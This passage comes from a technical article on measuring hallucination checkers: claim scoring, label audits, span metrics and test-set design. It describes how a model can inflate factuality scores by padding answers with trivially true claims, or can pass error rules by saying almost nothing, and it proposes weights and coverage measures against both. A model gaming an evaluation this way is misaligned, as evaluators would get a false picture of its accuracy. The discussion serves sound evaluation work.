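The share of supported claims depends on which claims the extractor lists. With the causal link included, the Harlow list has six claims, and the record supports two of them, the flood damage and the closure, for a score of 33%. If the extractor misses the causal link, which is false, the score rises to 40% even though the answer hasn't changed.

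A model can also raise the score by adding claims that are hard to get wrong. If the answer also said that the Harlow Bridge is a bridge, that it has an east pier, that floods involve water and that April comes before June, the score would rise to 60% even though every error remained. Restating the flood damage in four more ways would have the same effect.

Rewarding coverage makes this worse. With a target of ten supported claims, the four added claims raise $F_1@10$ from 0.25 to 0.60. This is a larger increase than in the plain share of supported claims, because each easy claim raises both precision and recall.

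Merging repeated claims removes the simplest form of padding, as long as causal claims stay on the list. In *Nomad*, Jia, Kamboj and colleagues (2026) measure redundancy separately, both between sections of a report and between reports, so that a high accuracy score cannot mask repetition.

Weights can deal with trivial claims. If $w_i$ is the importance of claim $i$ and $s_i$ is 1 when the claim is supported and 0 otherwise, the weighted share is

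$$P_w(y) = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Giving the four trivial claims a weight of 0 returns the Harlow score to 33%. Someone has to choose the weights, and should do so before seeing the verdicts. When a question's important facts are known, an evaluator can instead list them in advance and give credit only for those. Padding then doesn't raise the score, but the evaluator still has to check the rest of the answer for errors.

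An answer with a serious error fails the serious-error rule no matter how many true claims it also contains. However, a model can pass the rule by saying almost nothing. Reporting the number of serious errors alongside a measure of coverage makes it possible to detect both padding with true claims and saying too little.

Another remedy is to adjust for length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does this for HealthBench, which grades answers to health questions against lists of criteria. HealthBench does not measure factual accuracy alone, but it has a similar problem, because a longer answer has more chances to satisfy a criterion. For an average length of $L$ characters, the adjusted score is

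$$\text{adjusted} = \text{raw} - 2.99 \times \frac{L - 2000}{500}$$

GPT-5.5 had a raw score of 58.4 and averaged 2,313 characters, while GPT-6 Astra had a raw score of 56.9 and averaged 1,760. The length adjustment put Astra ahead, 58.3 to 56.5, but it penalises a useful warning as much as a repeated sentence of the same length.

### What the laboratories count

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish results on factual errors, but they use different units and different questions. The unit in the GPT-6 Astra system card is the whole answer. OpenAI took conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model, had the new model answer, and measured how often the answer contained any error and how often it repeated the reported one. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both. OpenAI warns that the rates are much higher than in ordinary use because the test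 uses cases where earlier models had failed. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for GPT-6.1 Terra, also has a section on cases that users flagged.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a lower figure for Astra, 4.2%, and 12.2% for Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark". This benchmark probably measures misleading claims that a model makes about its own capabilities, rather than errors about the world. The announcement describes a test of such claims on which Astra was three times less likely to err, which matches the ratio of the two percentages.

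Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that OpenAI also changed the number from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day of the launch. OpenAI attributed such changes to corrections and to small differences between test runs. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card did not give the number of test items. Without it, readers cannot judge how much of a difference might be due to chance.

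OpenAI has also published a claim-level comparison, reporting that GPT-5.5 Instant produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance, according to Claimer, an online evidence library. A relative drop does not show how common errors are, because a fall from 4% to 1.9% and one from 0.4% to 0.19% are both about 52.5%. If the figure compares the number of hallucinated claims rather than their rate, shorter answers could explain part of the drop.

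Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has separate sections on factual hallucinations, false premises and input hallucinations. A model that accepts a question's false assumption may not invent anything itself, and a single combined rate would not show which type of error a new model had reduced.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 1,000 questions with short factual answers, so there is almost no difference between checking a claim and checking the whole answer. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that accuracy on this test rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The models answered from memory, and the scores are weak evidence of whether they could write 40 correct claims in a row or connect them properly.

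The published figures are therefore not comparable:

| Model | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Incorrect claims | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Answers with at least one major error | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | Hallucinated claims on high-stakes questions, compared with GPT-5.3 Instant | 52.5% fewer |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apparently, misleading claims about the model's own capabilities | 4.2% |
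| Gemini 3 Pro | Short questions answered correctly from memory | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Long answers that address the request and stay within the document | 69.0% |

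## Testing the checker

Measuring a checker's recall or false positive rate requires answers whose errors are already known. People usually identify these errors, and their verdicts are called reference labels. A test counts every disagreement with a label as the checker's mistake, which is fair only if the labels are right.

### How often experts are right

Huang and colleagues measured this while building DeepFact-Bench, a collection of labelled claims from AI-written research reports. They recruited PhD students in fields such as control theory and public health. Each student wrote research questions on topics they had published on, then chose three of the resulting reports to check. The students labelled about 40 claims per report, mostly ones that were central to the report or that an automatic checker had marked as doubtful.

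A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. Most of these were real sentences that the researchers had altered, for example by reversing cause and effect, merging two separate facts or dropping a qualifier. Making a test this way takes little work, because the researcher only has to confirm that the change introduced an error. The other hidden tests were narrow claims that their cited sources clearly supported.

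The final test set has 143 hidden claims, 120 of them with planted errors. Working alone, the specialists labelled only 60.8% of the claims correctly and got about 56 wrong. At most 23 of those could be supported claims that they rejected, so they missed at least 33 planted errors on their own subjects. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because they knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests.

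### Auditing disputed verdicts

Huang and colleagues' remedy is a procedure called Audit-then-Score:

1. Experts label the claims to create the first version of the benchmark.
2. An AI checker, the "challenger", judges the same claims. Where it disagrees with a label, it submits its own verdict with evidence.
3. An auditor compares the two cases and accepts the challenge only if its evidence is stronger.
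4. The accepted changes produce a new version of the benchmark, and the challenger's score is its agreement with that version.

The same specialists audited three increasingly strong challengers, the last two of which were versions of DeepFact-Eval. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose to about 80% after the first audit, 86% after the second and 90.9% after the third. (The study counts four rounds because it includes the unaided one.)

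After the first audit, the labels were right on 80% of the hidden claims, compared with about 73% for the challenger alone and 61% for the specialists alone. The specialists corrected 22.4% of the labels after seeing a correct verdict from the challenger. They kept a correct label despite a wrong challenge in 13.3% of cases and gave up a correct label after a wrong challenge in 2.8%.

Some of the improvement may have come from the specialists looking at the same claims again. The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret because calling every hidden claim unsupported would have scored 84%, so specialists who merely became more suspicious would have improved too. Using equal numbers of supported and unsupported hidden claims would distinguish better judgement from greater suspicion.

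The whole project took over 400 expert-hours. For the test set, the audits took less time than the first, unaided round, which accounted for about two-thirds of the experts' time. The number of claims that needed their attention fell from 621 in that round to 182 in the last.

### When labels drift towards the models

The procedure reviews only disagreements, so an error that the expert and the challenger share stays in the benchmark. In the first audit, both were wrong on 11.2% of the hidden claims. After many rounds, the labels may also reflect how the challengers search and reason. A new version of the same checker could then score well partly because it resembles the systems that revised the labels.

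A model's suggestions can strongly influence annotators. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 crowdworkers in which those who saw a language model's suggested labels moved towards them. Using those workers' labels to evaluate the model raised its F1 by as much as 0.56 on some categories. The tasks were subjective, so the effect on factual verdicts is probably smaller.

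Huang and colleagues plan to keep testing the auditors with hidden claims and to have experts review the benchmark again once changes affect more than 5% of its verdicts. They also number each version so that each score refers to a fixed set of labels.

Two annotation projects use simple safeguards to keep a model from influencing people's judgements. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators see the model's output only after making their own judgement. In *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026), the person who settles a disagreement sees the labels in random order and doesn't know which came from a model. Neither safeguard reveals errors that the expert and the model share, so someone has to audit a random sample of the claims on which they agree.

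Older benchmarks need auditing too. DeepFact-Eval's verdicts differed from 29 of 188 labels in SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with research abstracts. In 12 of these cases, the abstract did not justify the label. For example, the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer was labelled "supported". The abstract reported no convincing association for common variants of the gene, so the claim overgeneralised in a way that a checker should catch.

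Label errors can also change which checker appears best. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) reports that correcting wrong labels and removing ambiguous claims significantly changed the ranking of fact-checking models. Some claims were ambiguous because the verdict depended on rounding, and others because the document was incomplete. Such claims belong in a separate set, since low confidence may be appropriate for them.

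### One output, several scores

Even with perfect labels, a checker's score depends on what counts as finding an error. Token F1 compares the marked text with the true errors token by token. *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of errors in scientific peer reviews, also scores whole spans under a strict rule, which requires identical boundaries, and a lenient rule, which accepts any mark that shares at least one token with a true span.

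A rule between these extremes uses intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P \cup G|}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is $|P \cap G| / |P \cup G|$, where $P$ is the text the detector marked and $G$ is the true error. If a detector marks four words and two of them are the whole error, the IoU is 2/4, or 0.5. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) applies this formula to all the marked characters in an answer at once. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) applies it to one span at a time and counts a span as found only if the IoU reaches 0.75. *ToolHACE* also gives each answer a yes-or-no label for whether the answer contains any error.

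Suppose an annotator marks four errors in the Harlow answer: "1931", "Ruth Adler", "therefore" and the whole last sentence. One detector finds all four but marks them loosely, as "in 1931", "Ruth Adler designed it", "therefore closed" and "cannot withstand floods". Another marks only the last sentence. A third marks only "April 1968", which is correct. Counting words as tokens, they score as follows:

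| Scoring rule | All four errors, loosely marked | Last sentence only | "April 1968" only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Span F1, any overlap | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Span F1, IoU of at least 0.75 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Yes-or-no label for the answer | Correct | Correct | Correct |

The detector that finds every error gets a perfect score under one span rule but zero under another that requires an IoU above 0.5, which none of its marks has. It also has a lower token F1 than the detector that misses three errors, since the last sentence contains 7 of the 11 marked words. The detector that flags a true date gets full credit for the answer-level label.

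Real detectors can differ just as much. ToolHACE tests replies that a language model writes after using a tool, such as a weather service. GPT-4o, prompted without examples, and ModernBERT-base, a small model trained on ToolHACE, had nearly the same span F1, about 0.66. On whole answers, GPT-4o's average F1 was 0.65 and ModernBERT-base's was 0.95. The span scores cover only answers for which the detector named the right type of error, so they are a poor measure of how many errors it missed altogether.

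Some errors have no span to mark. If a user asks for every event this week and the answer leaves one out, all the text in the answer may still be correct. ToolHACE therefore evaluates omissions only for the answer as a whole.

People would not score perfectly under these rules either. Belikova and Rykov treated one annotator's marks as a detector's output and compared them with the text most of the other annotators marked. The average F1 was 0.65 when they counted characters and 0.29 when they required identical spans. A detector with a character F1 of 0.65 on that data may be about as good as a person.

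They also propose accepting any mark that lies entirely inside a true span, so that a detector isn't penalised for being more precise than the annotator. But under this rule, a detector that marks a single character inside each error gets a perfect score, even though its IoU is only 0.03. The any-overlap score is the most useful one for a tool that directs readers to suspect text, as long as it is reported with a token score to show when marks are much too long or too short.

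### Similar accuracy, different verdicts

Two checkers can have the same score on the same labels and still disagree about which claims are wrong. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared five verifiers on 14 datasets of claims paired with source documents. The best two were GPT-4 Turbo, with an average balanced accuracy of 76.2%, and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a small open model, with 77.4%.

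Godbole and Jia measured the overlap between the two verifiers by dividing the number of claims both flagged by the number at least one flagged. If each flags 100 claims and 60 of them are the same, the overlap is 60/140, or 43%. The overlap was below 50% on 5 of the 14 datasets and below 65% on 9. A developer who studied only the claims flagged by one verifier could therefore see a skewed sample of a system's errors.

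Checkers with the same balanced accuracy can also differ in the errors they make. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and caught 53% of the unsupported ones. Bespoke-MiniCheck had almost the reverse rates and the same balanced accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo is therefore better suited to avoiding false alarms, and Bespoke-MiniCheck to finding unsupported claims.

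These tendencies distort estimates of how often a system makes unsupported claims. On summaries of media interviews, GPT-4 Turbo, used as a verifier, underestimated the share of unsupported claims by up to 12.9 percentage points, depending on which system wrote the summaries. It underestimated the share of summaries with at least one unsupported claim by up to 29.8 points, because its errors on individual claims add up over a summary. Another verifier with the same balanced accuracy overestimated both shares.

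The verifiers also relied on wording shared with the source. On summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that reused much of the source's text. Relational errors such as "Ruth Adler designed it" often reuse the source's words, so verifiers may miss many of them.

Adjusting a verifier's threshold on labelled examples can make its estimated error rates more accurate. On RAGTruth, Godbole and Jia chose a threshold that gave the right error rate for one system's answers, then applied it to five other systems. The average misestimate fell from 14.4 points to 3.4 on question answering and from 15.4 to 6.0 on texts written from business data. Choosing the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy instead made the estimates worse on all four parts of RAGTruth. The verifiers are from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may be more accurate, but a developer would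 need labelled examples to find out.

### Changing the final answer

A detector can also get the right verdict for the wrong reason. Many systems that check a model's written reasoning compare several attempts at the same question. They may appear to evaluate the reasoning when they only detect that the final answers differ.

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by editing the end of each attempt. One edit, FORCE, replaces the final answer with the correct one, written in a standard form. The other, REMOVE, deletes the steps that state the answer. Both leave the earlier reasoning unchanged, and each attempt keeps its original label of right or wrong.

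Suppose a model is asked why the Harlow Bridge closed. It reasons that a flood damaged the pier in April and the bridge closed in June, so the damage must have caused the closure. Its final answer is "flood damage". FORCE would change that answer to "a tunnel replaced it", and REMOVE would delete it. Both leave the false inference in place, so a detector that judges the reasoning should still flag the attempt as suspicious.

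Zollicoffer and colleagues tested seven existing detectors on four sets of problems, with ten attempts per question from each of five models. One of the detectors, RACE, is designed to assess reasoning as well as answers. On difficult science questions answered by Gemma-3-27B, RACE's AUC was 0.24 under FORCE and 0.59 under REMOVE. Under FORCE, it did much worse than guessing, usually rating wrong attempts as less suspicious than right ones.

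A detector that only counts matching final answers had an AUC of exactly 0.50 under FORCE on every set, because FORCE makes all the answers match. This rules out using the detector to judge reasoning, but it may still be useful for predicting wrong answers.

The researchers' own detector, TRACT, uses simple features of the text, such as hedging words, question marks, step length and the vocabulary that different attempts share. Its AUC for the same science questions was 0.74 under both tests, partly because TRACT discards the answer announcement before computing its features. This stability doesn't guarantee accuracy. On puzzles about tracking swapped objects, answered by Amazon's Nova Pro, TRACT's AUC was 0.45 under both tests, slightly worse than guessing.

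Passing FORCE and REMOVE is therefore necessary but not sufficient, as Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge. FORCE can add a clue, since a detector might pick up the mismatch it creates between the reasoning and the stated answer. The labels are also imperfect, because an attempt that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning counts as right. Both tests need a question with one standard answer, so most long reports would require a different kind of edit.

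### Building a test set

Developers should start by testing a checker on their own material, because its performance can vary between collections. Huang and Lane found that a detector trained on RAGTruth had a token F1 of 0.84 on RAGTruth summaries but only 0.32 and 0.36 on summaries from two other collections.

A practical first step is to collect answers that people have confirmed against a source, then make copies with one planted error each. For the Harlow Bridge, the four kinds of error could be:

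| Error | Planted text | Change to the record that would make it correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong detail | "The Harlow Bridge opened in 1931." | Change the opening year to 1931 |
| False relation | "Ruth Adler designed it." | Swap Adler's and Reid's roles |
| False causal link | "The bridge therefore closed that June." | Give the flood damage as the reason, and delete the repair and the tunnel |
| Overgeneralisation | "Bridges of this type cannot withstand floods." | Add an engineering survey that establishes this, and delete the repair |

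The last column produces matched correct answers, in which the text is identical but the evidence supports it. Ivanov and colleagues used such pairs after finding that a detector could recognise some errors without comparing the answer with the evidence. In one category of error, 99% of the examples ended with an offer beginning "Would you like". Answers with unsupported additions were also longer than correct ones, and answers with omissions were shorter.

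Matched pairs that keep the answer the same but change the record reveal a checker that flags every "therefore". Such a checker would catch a false causal link but also flag the same sentence when the record confirms it. A probe that doesn't use the record would give both versions the same score, so testing it requires pairs in which the answer changes, such as "Ruth Adler designed it" and "Tomas Reid designed it".

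To measure the effect of length, the developer can put the same errors into answers with about 5 claims and answers with about 40. Some of the long answers should mention the flood and the closure several sentences apart, because a checker that reads only a few sentences at a time may miss the connection. The developer also needs fully correct answers of both lengths to measure false alarms per answer.

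The results should stay separate. These are invented figures for a checker tested on 50 errors of each kind at each length:

| Error | Caught in short answers | Caught in long answers | Matched correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong detail | 96% | 90% | 4% |
| False relation | 84% | 66% | 8% |
| False causal link | 62% | 58% | 56% |
| Overgeneralisation | 40% | 12% | 6% |

The checker has two problems that the overall recall of 63.5% would not show. It rarely flags overgeneralisations in long answers. It seems to do better on causal links, but it flags correct ones almost as often as false ones, so it barely distinguishes between them.

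With 50 examples, a measured recall of 80% is consistent with a true recall of about 67% to 89%. With 200, the range narrows to about 74% to 85%. Ten versions of one answer provide less information than ten unrelated answers, so the examples should come from many sources. For the same reason, Huang and colleagues resampled whole reports instead of single claims when they estimated the uncertainty in their results. All versions of an answer should also be in the same set, either the one used to choose the threshold or the one used for the final test.

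A new checker is worth comparing with a simple baseline, such as asking a language model to judge the answer. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) found that this was competitive with more elaborate detectors. If the new checker can't beat the baseline on the developer's own test set, its extra complexity is hard to justify.

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than those a model makes naturally, so the test set also needs a random sample of unedited answers. Two people should check these answers against the evidence before seeing the checker's verdicts, and a third should settle disagreements without knowing who gave which label. They need to read whole answers, including the parts the checker passed, because otherwise the results would omit errors that both the checker and the claim extractor missed, such as a false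 "therefore". They also need to record which sentences a reader must combine to see each error.
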